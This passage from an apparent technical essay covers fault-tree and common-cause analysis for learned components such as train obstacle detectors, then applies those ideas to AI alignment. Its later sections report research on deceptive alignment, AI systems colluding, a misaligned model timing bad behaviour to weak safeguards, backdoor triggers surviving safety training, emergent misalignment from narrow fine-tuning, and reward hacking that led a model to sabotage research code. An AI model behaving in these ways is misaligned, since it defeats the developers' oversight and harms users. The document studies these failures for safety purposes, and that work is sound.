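Omitting an event from the tree can distort the estimated failure rate more than a wrong probability can. This tree has no event for a deer that steps out too close to the train. If that happens in 1 of every 100 encounters, the failure rate is about nine thousand times the tree's estimate. Birnbaum importance can't reveal the omission, because it ranks only the events in the tree.

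### Harm without a broken part

When the train's camera detector misses a branch in the snow, nothing is broken. The lens is clean, the processor works correctly, and the network produces the output its weights specify. Safety engineers traditionally concentrated on failures and, as McDermid and colleagues point out, assumed that a system working as intended was safe. This assumption is much harder to defend for a learned part, because nobody has fully specified what it should do.

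The car industry now has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that it covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the intended function itself, while ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. An insufficiency of specification means that the requirements leave something out, such as the need for the train's detector to report obstacles lower than 30 centimetres. A performance insufficiency means that the system can't do what it should, such as recognise a branch under snow. Either may stay harmless until a triggering condition, such as snowfall, activates it.

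In a fault tree, a broken part is an ordinary basic event. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of an image sensor from records of similar sensors, and the rate will be much the same on any railway line with a similar climate. A functional insufficiency is easier to represent as two events under an AND gate, where the triggering condition occurs and the detector fails to cope with it. The second probability has to be conditional on the first. If 1 in 10 obstacles is encountered in snow and the camera misses 1 in 10 of those, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. Moving the train to a snowier line raises this probability even if the camera is unchanged. A spare camera with the same network would help if a sensor broke, but not if the network had never learned to recognise obstacles in snow.

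Marc Zeller of Siemens combined the two kinds of event in one diagram in *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (2022). The diagram extends the component fault tree, which gives each part of a design its own small tree and shows which failures can pass from one part to the next. Engineers can model a part once and reuse it. In an example from *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021), two identical processors share a power supply, and the engineers draw the processor's tree once, use it twice and connect both copies to that supply. They can also convert the result into an ordinary fault tree, as *ArChes* (2021) explains.

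Zeller adds events called deficiencies to fault trees, each of which combines a weakness with the conditions that trigger it. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, he applies the method to a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and uses a learned camera detector to find pedestrians. The rover's two hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. Engineers can list the cut sets that lead to each hazard and see which combinations of failures and deficiencies have no safeguard. But they can't calculate how likely the hazards are because, according to Zeller, there is no method yet for assigning probabilities to deficiencies. He also notes that it is sometimes better to show the weakness and its trigger as separate events.

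The probabilities are especially hard to determine for a supplier that does not know where its component will be used. Under ISO 21448, the supplier may assume how a vehicle will use the component, then derive the relevant insufficiencies and how often each is allowed to occur. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies this approach to software that plans a car's path. These rates are targets, and the vehicle's maker still has to check that its use of the component matches the supplier's assumptions. McDermid and colleagues have found this kind of analysis difficult in practice even for an electric motor, since a car may have a motor for each wheel or just one on the rear axle.

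### An underwater inspection vehicle

Dong and colleagues analysed an underwater vehicle from its hazards down to a learned component, and tested the vehicle in simulation. The vehicle follows a route, finds and inspects objects such as pipelines while keeping a safe distance, and then docks in a cage. It has eight thrusters, a stereo camera and a sonar. A learned detector, YOLOv3, recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

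The team first ran a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts use guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to ask what would happen if each flow of material or information in a design deviated from its intended value. For example, a misclassification could send a wrong value from the object detector to the path planner. The vehicle might then navigate erratically, come too close to an object or hit it. The study led to three suggested safeguards: acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and a rule that the vehicle keeps its maximum safe distance when it is uncertain.

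A HAZOP table is hard to turn directly into a fault tree, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. The team therefore wrote out the chains of events that led from each cause to a consequence. The chain that began with a misclassification and ended with the loss of a safe distance became one path in a fault tree. Engineers can then calculate the probability of the top event from the basic events, or divide a tolerable risk among the basic events. The accompanying assurance case includes a side claim that the fault tree analysis is sufficient, so any missing event would make that claim false.

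The basic event for the classifier needs a probability, for which Dong and colleagues developed their reliability model. It divides the possible inputs into small regions in which the correct answer should be the same. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that region. An ordinary test counts errors on the original images, but this method also tests the model on many slightly altered versions of them.

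The two measures can rank classifiers differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained classifier misclassified 8.5 per cent of the test images, but the reliability model estimated the classifier's probability of misclassification at 31.5 per cent. Dong and colleagues then trained a second classifier on deliberately disturbed images. Its test error was higher, at 16.3 per cent, but its estimated probability of misclassification was only 9.7 per cent. An engineer's choice between the two would therefore depend on which measure they entered in the fault tree. The estimates are more relevant if small disturbances are common in service. However, they assume that all variations within a region are equally likely, which engineers would have to justify for each application.

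For the underwater vehicle, the team compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into eight numbers to make the calculation feasible. Training on disturbed images again improved the reliability estimate but reduced the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds objects. The mean over the six objects fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on the test images, and the score for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71. A single figure for the detector would not show this difference, which matters because a fault tree for failed docking needs a probability for the cage, while a tree for collisions needs probabilities for the objects the vehicle might hit.

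The study does not calculate the probability of losing a safe distance. It develops arguments only for classification, although an object detector can also report an object in the wrong place or too late, or lose track of it. The team suggests deciding how safe the vehicle should be by comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but notes that there is little data on their performance. The study shows how the parts of the analysis fit together but does not establish whether the vehicle is safe enough.

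### Obstacle detection on trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the probability of a top event for a driverless freight train that runs at up to 120 kilometres per hour. It sets the tolerable rate of missed obstacles at 1 in 10 million hours. Each detection module has two cameras. A neural network examines the images from one, and conventional software examines those from the other. The module reports an obstacle if either of them does.

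Published results suggested to them that neither kind of software would miss fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles. For their example they take a miss rate of 4 per cent for each, so a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent. They suppose that an obstacle or a spell of poor visibility occurs twice a day. A single module would then miss an obstacle about once in 7,500 hours, which is more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. They therefore propose three modules, with the train braking unless all three agree that the track is clear:

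Rate = (2/24) × (0.04 × 0.04)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate if all six detectors fail independently. But fog and snow could affect all the cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues rely on the cameras to detect unusable images and stop the train. That works for a lens covered in snow, but a clear picture of a snow-covered branch would have no image fault to detect.

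In Gleirscher and colleagues' model, the failure probability of a module is close to the product of the two miss rates. Faults in the cameras and voting hardware hardly matter, so most of the risk comes from software that works as built. This complicates certification because the relevant European railway standard accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They instead use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for failures caused by imperfect learning.

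The miss rates in the calculation are illustrative, but the paper also proposes a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network can't recognise. The method is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to get at least one coupon of every type. Engineers divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. They then suppose there is one more class, which the network always misses, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an example. If the class makes up 1 in 1,000 images, about 3,000 draws give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If none appears, the engineers can be fairly confident that no such class is that common in the database. The test can't detect kinds of obstacle that the database leaves out.

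The German research project safe.trAIn, which had 16 partners and ran from 2022 to March 2025, aimed to develop a safety case for a driverless regional train. Zeller announced that it would use component fault and deficiency trees to assess learned obstacle detection, but the results in his 2025 presentation, *safe.trAIn*, include no fault tree. The project's safety argument rests instead on a controlled development process, redundancy, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in service.

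The safe.trAIn project's target, derived from a comparison with human drivers, was for the perception system to miss about 1 per cent of obstacles. The two detectors on the invented train together miss only 1 in a million, which is far more optimistic. The project's design would still suit a fault tree, because it combines cameras and lidar with both learned and conventional detectors.

The harder problem is finding the probabilities. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the project listed 22 safety concerns about AI and could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the relevant ones: the gap between synthetic and real images, unreliability in rare situations, uncertainty in the model's outputs, and changes in the data over time. The first would affect any miss rate measured in simulation, and the last could make a correct rate out of date.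 The project dismissed a related concern, that the meaning of an obstacle might change, reasoning that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. There were also no established standards to follow, and *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the partners wrote two of their own.

A tree for the whole railway can include protections outside the train. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) identifies existing safety barriers that can partly or completely offset failures of automated train functions and estimates how effective they would be without a driver. Each barrier adds an event to an AND gate, which allows a higher failure rate for the automated functions. The analysis assumes that the barriers are fully independent of those functions and describes the barriers as preconditions for safe automated operation. If a railway removed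 a barrier, it would have to recalculate the requirements on the train.

### The STPA objection

Nancy Leveson, who criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, also objects to methods that explain accidents as chains of failures. She argues that many accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified. Engineers who begin by asking what could break will overlook these interactions.

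Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Engineers draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the system, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for circumstances in which these dangerous cases could arise, whether or not a part has failed.

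For the train's brake command, the first possibility is the collision already discussed, and the second is the train's other hazard, hard braking for no reason. The command could also stop too soon, which can endanger the train even when none of the three basic events in the fault tree has occurred. Suppose the train brakes for a fallen tree as it enters a bend, and the tree passes out of the detectors' view. The detectors correctly stop reporting an obstacle, the brake controller releases the brake as its designers specified, and the train speeds up towards the tree.

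A basic event in a fault tree need not be a broken part. "The controller releases the brake while the obstacle is hidden" can go into the tree as a new cut set, just as a miss in snow can. But this does not answer Leveson's point about what engineers are likely to think of. The most sensible response is to find the events with another method and combine them in a tree, as Dong and colleagues did with HAZOP. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to find the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 addresses. STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can't replace the tree for a manager who needs to know whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000.

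Leveson's objection is harder to answer when timing and feedback matter. A tree with only AND and OR gates records which events occur but not their order. Some trees add a gate that requires events to happen in a given sequence, but loops are harder to represent. For example, braking changes the images from the train's camera, which in turn affect the braking. Bansal and colleagues extend a fault tree so that a fault passes from one function to the next only with some probability, and they explicitly assume that there are no such loops. Their assumption is reasonable for a single pass from the sensors to the controls. To analyse the train at the bend, engineers would have to follow the loop over many passes, for example in a simulation.

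## When several parts of the argument share an assumption

The fault tree's estimate of 1.1 failures per million encounters for the driverless train in clear weather holds only if the camera and the lidar miss obstacles independently. The calculation for snow changed only the camera's miss rate. But falling snow also scatters the lidar's pulses, and a drift can bury a branch so that neither detector finds it.

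Shared assumptions are easy to overlook in a safety case drawn as a tree. The train's camera claim relies on the assumption that the test images represent the line. The lidar claim relies on 5,000 trials on a test track, and therefore on an unwritten assumption that the track resembles the line. Different engineers may have written the two branches in different words, and a reviewer who follows one branch down to its evidence doesn't see the other. A single snowfall makes both assumptions false. Snow on the rails may also lengthen the stopping distance, which would weaken the brake claim too.

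Goal Structuring Notation lets a writer attach one assumption to several claims, but the writer first has to notice that the claims share it. The train's case includes the assumption that the detectors miss obstacles independently, but the diagram doesn't connect that assumption to the weather.

### Snow as a common cause

A common cause is one condition that makes several supposedly separate protections or pieces of evidence fail together. Suppose that snow raises the miss rate of both detectors to 1 in 10, and that 1 encounter in 100 takes place in snow. Even if the detectors' misses are independent of each other during a snowfall, both detectors miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 obstacle in 100. The overall failure rate is then:

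0.99 × 0.0000011 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The average failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, some ninety times the estimate for independent detectors, and snow accounts for 99 per cent of it. The average is still within the railway's limit of 2 in 10,000, but on a snowy night the train's failure rate is fifty times that limit.

Testing each detector separately would not reveal the problem, even if the tests covered the whole year. Each detector's average miss rate is about 2 in 1,000, which is correct. Multiplying the two averages gives about 4 in a million, but both detectors actually miss about 101 obstacles in a million. The difference is the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

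P(both miss) = average of C × average of L + cov(C, L)

C and L are the miss rates of the camera and the lidar in a given type of weather. Here the product of their averages is 0.000004 and their covariance is 0.000097. To estimate the covariance, the engineers need to test both detectors on the same obstacles in the same weather.

Knowing the common cause also changes which improvements are worth making. Making the camera ten times better in clear weather would reduce the overall failure rate by less than 1 per cent. If the lidar missed only 1 obstacle in 1,000 in snow, the overall rate would fall to about 2 in a million. The railway could also slow its trains when it snows.

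### The beta-factor model

Engineers can do this calculation only if they know about the snow. Often they suspect that common causes exist but can't list them, so they include a general allowance for them. The nuclear industry led this work. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to 1975. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the beta-factor model the de facto standard because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

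The model divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β has a cause that makes all the redundant components fail together, and the rest are independent. For two detectors with the same miss rate q:

P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If 5 per cent of misses have a common cause and q is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 5 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the first term, βq. The table compares this with the other estimates for the train, including the brake.

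| Method | Miss rate of each detector | Train's failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 1,000, clear weather | 1.1 |
| Independent misses | 2 in 1,000, yearly average | 4.1 |
| Beta factor of 5 per cent | 1 in 1,000, clear weather | 51 |
| Beta factor of 5 per cent | 2 in 1,000, yearly average | 103 |
| Separate calculation for snow | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 in snow | 101 |

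With the yearly average, the beta-factor model gives nearly the same answer as the separate calculation for snow, but it doesn't show that the failures happen in snow. Choosing β is also difficult. Engineers score a system's design and operation using a checklist in IEC 61508, then convert the scores into a value for β. A value that suits pumps or relays may be far too low for learned components. For two cameras running the same network on nearly the same image, β would be close to 1.

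In this model, adding more redundant parts soon stops helping, because a third detector would reduce the independent term to almost nothing but leave βq unchanged. The three detection modules on the driverless freight train described earlier beat the target by a factor of almost 300, on the assumption that they fail independently. If 5 per cent of each module's misses had a cause common to all three, the train would miss obstacles about 67 times as often as the target allows. The train would meet the target only if no more than about 1 in 1,300 of each module's misses had a common cause.

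Engineers can at least check for known kinds of shared dependency. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that learn, points out that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power. A sensible approach is to calculate the effect of each known common cause separately and keep a beta factor for the unknown ones.

### People and equipment in several branches

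A single fault can also undermine several pieces of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after engineers who had already issued a safety case discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, and those tests supported many branches of the argument. Unlike the train in snow, the machine may have been safe, but the engineers had lost much of their reason for believing so.

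Hobbs and colleagues wanted to find such weaknesses before anyone issues a case. Their example is a system that helps drive a train. It reads the train's speed from a lidar pointed at the ground, its position from satellites, and its permission to proceed from a beacon on the track. It advises the driver and can apply power or the brakes itself. An independent monitor makes a rougher calculation and stops the train if a command looks unsafe. The monitor uses the same sensors, so a wrong speed reading could make both calculations wrong.

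The safety case for this system has 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 pieces of evidence. Its top claim depends on the company's safety culture, the rigour of the engineering, and the monitoring of the system after delivery. To the evidence, Hobbs and colleagues added annotations that a normal case leaves out:

- who produced the evidence and who approved it
- the serial numbers of the equipment
- the dates and times of submission and approval
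- the number of pages and how formal the document is
- whether the approver reviewed the content or only confirmed that colleagues had followed the right process

A short program then searched for suspicious patterns, such as a document that nobody had approved or an engineer who had approved many reports in a short time. For example, it flagged a 29-page report on the system's availability because Jane Green had approved it 2 hours and 52 minutes after its author submitted it, which the program treated as too fast for a full review. The program then looked for everything else she had approved, lowered confidence in all of it at once, and recalculated the tree with noisy-OR and noisy-AND.

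Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68 per cent because Green had approved almost all of the verification reports. A fall of that size would take confidence from 90 per cent to about 29 per cent. An ordinary sensitivity analysis could not have found this because it changes only one piece of evidence at a time. The exact figure means little, since it depends on link strengths that somebody chose and on how much doubt the program applied. The result also does not show that Green did anything wrong, as she may just read quickly. But it gives the company a good reason to ask a second engineer to check some of her approvals.

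The method depends on accurate records, which Hobbs and colleagues found tedious to enter by hand, especially the dates. In a real company, the program could take most of them from the system that stores the documents. Annotation could also continue indefinitely, since a fault might come from the supplier of a piece of equipment or of its components. People can also cheat, for example by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it. The example is artificial, and the method still needs a trial on a larger, real safety case.

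The program is also limited for machine learning systems because it finds evidence with the same name or serial number attached, and an assumption has no evidence beneath it to annotate. None of the annotations in the example would have linked the train's two detectors to snow. To make that link, the railway would have to record the weather and season of every test, which it would do only if somebody already thought they mattered. For a learned component, it would also make sense to record the source of the training data, the annotators, the simulator, and any existing model the developers started from.

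### Why a second line of evidence can disappoint

The safety case for the software that shuts down Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two lines of evidence to support the same claim. One was about the quality of the design process and the other was about the finished software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much confidence a second line of evidence can add.

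In their simplest example, each line gives 90 per cent confidence in the claim if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. They cautiously treat a line with a false assumption as worthless, so one line alone gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. They also treat two sound lines as no better than one. With two lines, confidence is at least:

0.9 × (1 − r)

Here r is the probability that both assumptions are false. Confidence rises to 89.1 per cent if r is 1 per cent, as it would be for independent assumptions, and to 85.5 per cent if r is 5 per cent. If the two assumptions are always false together, r is 10 per cent and the second line of argument does not raise confidence.

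Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions will be independent in practice. Engineers who learn that their tests did not represent real use may reasonably wonder whether they also misunderstood the system when they specified it. Using more people does not guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists around the world had been overconfident for more than a century.

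Bloomfield and Rushby show how much doubt about independence can matter. If tests give 95 per cent confidence and a static analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, the two together give 99.5 per cent if they are independent. But if engineers are only 90 per cent sure that the two are diverse and independent enough, their method reduces the result to about 89.5 per cent, less than the tests alone gave. This seems too low. If the analysis merely repeated what the tests had shown, the tests would still give 95 per cent, and overall confidence would be about 99 per cent. A result as low as 89.5 per cent is reasonable only if a failure of independence would also discredit the tests.

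A false assumption shared by two lines of evidence could undermine both. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study this with a Bayesian network. The claim is that a program fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One line of evidence is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the program meets its specification. The tests depend on the oracle, which decides whether each output is right, and the proof depends on the specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too.

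In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and there is a 10 per cent chance that both are wrong. The proof alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and the tests alone leave 7.4 per cent. Multiplying the two would give less than 1 per cent, but the network gives 6.2 per cent, so adding the proof to the tests barely reduces the doubt. In another example, each line of argument alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 per cent, so a second line can be well worth having.

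The link between errors in the oracle and errors in the specification can affect the remaining doubt more than anything else. Littlewood and Wright assume a 20 per cent chance that the specification is wrong and a perfectly reliable proof procedure, then compare two extremes with the same evidence. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the doubt after both lines of argument is 0.022 per cent. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8 per cent, about 450 times as high.

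A favourable result from a second line of argument can even reduce confidence in a claim. In one example, 10,006 successful tests raised confidence from 80 to 99.96 per cent, but a successful proof then reduced it to 96.7 per cent. The assessor had initially thought the program had less than a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, even if the specification was correct. The model also assumes that any program passes a proof against a wrong specification. A successful proof was therefore much more likely if the specification was wrong than if it was correct. The proof raised the probability that both the specification and the oracle were wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent, which undermined the tests as well.

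Littlewood and Wright found this example by numerical search, and they doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs. Their model is also simple and assumes that the tests represent real use perfectly. More importantly, it shows that nobody can combine two arguments correctly without also modelling what connects them. For example, if the railway added a year of running with a human driver to its summer test images, and the winter was mild, neither source of evidence would include snow. The railway would learn more from a few weeks on a snowy line, despite far fewer encounters.

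### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

AI companies often describe their safety plans as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that others still work when one fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the techniques for aligning AI systems would fail in the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 1 in 10. Even if only 5 per cent of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten (a beta factor of 5 per cent), it would be about 1 in 200.

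They compare seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces many of those ratings with ones from another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
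- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai consider seven conditions under which each technique might fail. They reached their verdicts by reasoning from published research and did no experiments. The table gives the verdicts from their summary.

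| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong deceptive alignment appears early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
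| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| The model generalises from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

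Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap most, sharing five of the seven conditions. Adding them to the usual way of training language models takes few extra resources. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but need much more resources. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because these techniques clearly share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. However, they note that nobody has shown debate working in a highly capable general model.

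The verdicts are tentative, and some are inconsistent. For instance, according to the summary, iterated amplification is not susceptible to deception or collusion, but according to the discussion, models working on different subtasks might deceive and collude. If the discussion is right, only debate and Scientist AI would protect against early deception.

Two techniques with the same weakness may also fail at different times. Human feedback breaks down when people can no longer tell whether an answer is true. Weak-to-strong generalisation might keep working past that point if each generation of models can supervise the next, and fail only when one generation is far more capable than the last. A shared entry in the table is therefore a reason to suspect that failures are correlated, but not a measure of how strongly. Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence of failures that coincide. Hubinger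 and colleagues gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove it.

The choice of techniques also affects the conclusion. Three of the seven are variations on one training method, so some overlap was almost certain. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety tests and other controls on a finished model, which they consider promising additional layers. Their results therefore support the narrower conclusion that adding AI feedback to human feedback gives much less extra protection than counting the techniques would suggest.

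### An adversary who creates correlations

A reader on the LessWrong forum raised another objection in response to the online magazine Foom's article about the paper. The reader argued that when the threat is an intelligent adversary, it doesn't matter whether failures are normally correlated, because the adversary can make them happen at the same time. The article's writer accepted the criticism.

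The train example supports the objection. Snow falls regardless of how well the detectors work in it, so engineers can estimate how often both will miss an obstacle. But a saboteur can try different objects until one escapes both detectors, then put that object on the track. The chance that both miss it is then close to 1, however low their miss rates are on ordinary obstacles. Similarly, a misaligned model that could detect when several safeguards were weak might behave well until they were. Against such a model, the figure of 1 in 10 billion for ten independent techniques would be meaningless.

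Studying correlations between failures is still useful against an adversary, because an adversary can make failures coincide only if it can cause each of them. One trick is enough if every safeguard has the same weakness, but otherwise the adversary needs several tricks that work at the same moment, and each attempt to find them gives the developers a chance to notice. Dung and Mai also include deception and collusion among their conditions, so they do not treat every failure as an accident. Developers can use a list of shared weaknesses to decide which attacks to try first. They should try each attack against all the safeguards together, because separate tests can't show whether one attack defeats them all.

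## Why a training process does not divide into parts that fail separately

The driverless train's camera, lidar and brake are separate devices. Engineers can test each one, look for conditions such as snow that affect several of them, and combine the results in a fault tree. The training process behind the camera's detector involves data sources, a loss function and a series of training stages, but a developer who discovers a fault in one of these, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images, usually can't calculate its effect on the finished model.

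### Four conditions for analysing components

Fault trees and component sensitivity analysis depend on four conditions, which the train meets fairly well and a training run does not.

| Condition | The train | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| The parts have boundaries. | Engineers can remove the brake and test it on a rig. | Every example changes the same set of weights. |
| Engineers can observe and estimate each part's failures. | The brake made 40,000 stops on the rig without failing. | A batch of data has no failure rate until training combines it with everything else the model learns. |
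| Engineers know how the parts' failures depend on one another. | Tests of both detectors in the same weather can measure how often they fail together. | The effect of one batch depends on the other batches and on their order. |
| A rule gives the system's failures from those of its parts. | The gates of the fault tree follow from the train's design. | Nobody has a rule that gives a model's behaviour from its training data. |

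These difficulties come from how training works. At each step, the procedure adjusts the weights w using a batch of examples b:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(bₜ; wₜ)

Here L is the average loss on the batch, ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases L fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The step depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. The same thousand images can therefore push the weights one way early in training and another way later, and no group of weights in the finished model comes from those images alone.

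Most training examples probably have a negligible effect on most behaviours, but developers can't tell which ones without measuring their effects.

They also need to know whether the effects of different data add up. Suppose r is the rate at which a model misbehaves after training on some common data plus slice A, slice B, both or neither. The interaction between the slices is:

r(A and B) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither)

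If a model trained with neither slice misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the rate is 2 in 1,000 with A alone and 3 in 1,000 with B alone, then the rate with both should be 4 in 1,000 if the effects are additive. If the true rate is 50 in 1,000, the interaction accounts for the other 46, and studying A and B separately would not have revealed it.

Fault trees represent interactions too, using AND gates. Engineers know where to put the gates because they designed the machine. For a training run, they would have to find the interactions by experiment. Even 20 slices of data form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

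### Who has made this argument

The closest published version of this argument is *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although it does not discuss fault trees. According to the agenda, developers select and filter their training data but still treat the final mixture as a "largely undifferentiated soup", and they lack tools that can reliably detect, add or remove particular patterns in it. The agenda asks for a theory of interactions that would predict behaviours that appear only when a model learns from several kinds of data together. It also asks how much the order of the data matters, and even ten slices of data can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

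AISI adds that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different models. Some memorise their data while others learn general rules. A developer who repeats a run may therefore get a different model without changing any of the listed parts. AISI's agenda presents all of these as research problems and doesn't claim that they are unsolvable. But AISI thinks high assurance that a training method produces safe AI will probably require understanding how data determines behaviour.

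Lee and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, saying that a model's capabilities emerge from both its data and the scale of training, and that arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues more generally that decomposition is impractical for complex systems because some of their properties emerge from interactions between components. This is a weaker argument about training because it applies equally to the train, whose detectors and brake controller can cause an accident even when they all work as designed.

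Developers could avoid the problem by drawing the whole model as one basic event, "the model misbehaves". This would simplify the fault tree, but they would still need a probability for the event, and the tree would not help them find one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from earlier technological disasters, criticises treating large models as single components. Such a component contains a vast number of other components, inputs and human decisions.

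### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Experiments can test whether training data on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Selecting the questions raised that figure, and the rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

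The more serious failures were outside the model's code, but a developer who listed "coding examples" as a part of the training process would naturally have looked for that part's failures in the code.

One of the control experiments poses an even greater problem for a component analysis. Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The resulting model showed almost no broad misalignment. The effect of the flawed code therefore depends on the text around it, so engineers cannot measure it once and record it as a fixed value.

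In another experiment, the training data contained flawed code only after a particular trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so ordinary tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code, and in models with as few as half a billion weights. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

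These experiments used small, concentrated sets of bad examples, but a developer's training data would normally have a few bad examples among many good ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and also became more likely to sabotage research code and cooperate with malicious users. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but most of the broader misalignment disappeared, so the effects of the same fault again depended heavily on its context.

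Later training can also cancel the effect of earlier training. A team at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its normal behaviour. This is encouraging for developers who discover a problem, but it also means that nobody can judge the effect of a bad batch of data without knowing what the model learned afterwards.

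### Poisoning with a near-constant number of documents

A sensitivity analysis often weights each part by its share of the whole. For training data, the obvious weight for a source is the fraction of the data it supplies, which assumes that a source supplying one document in a million can do little harm.

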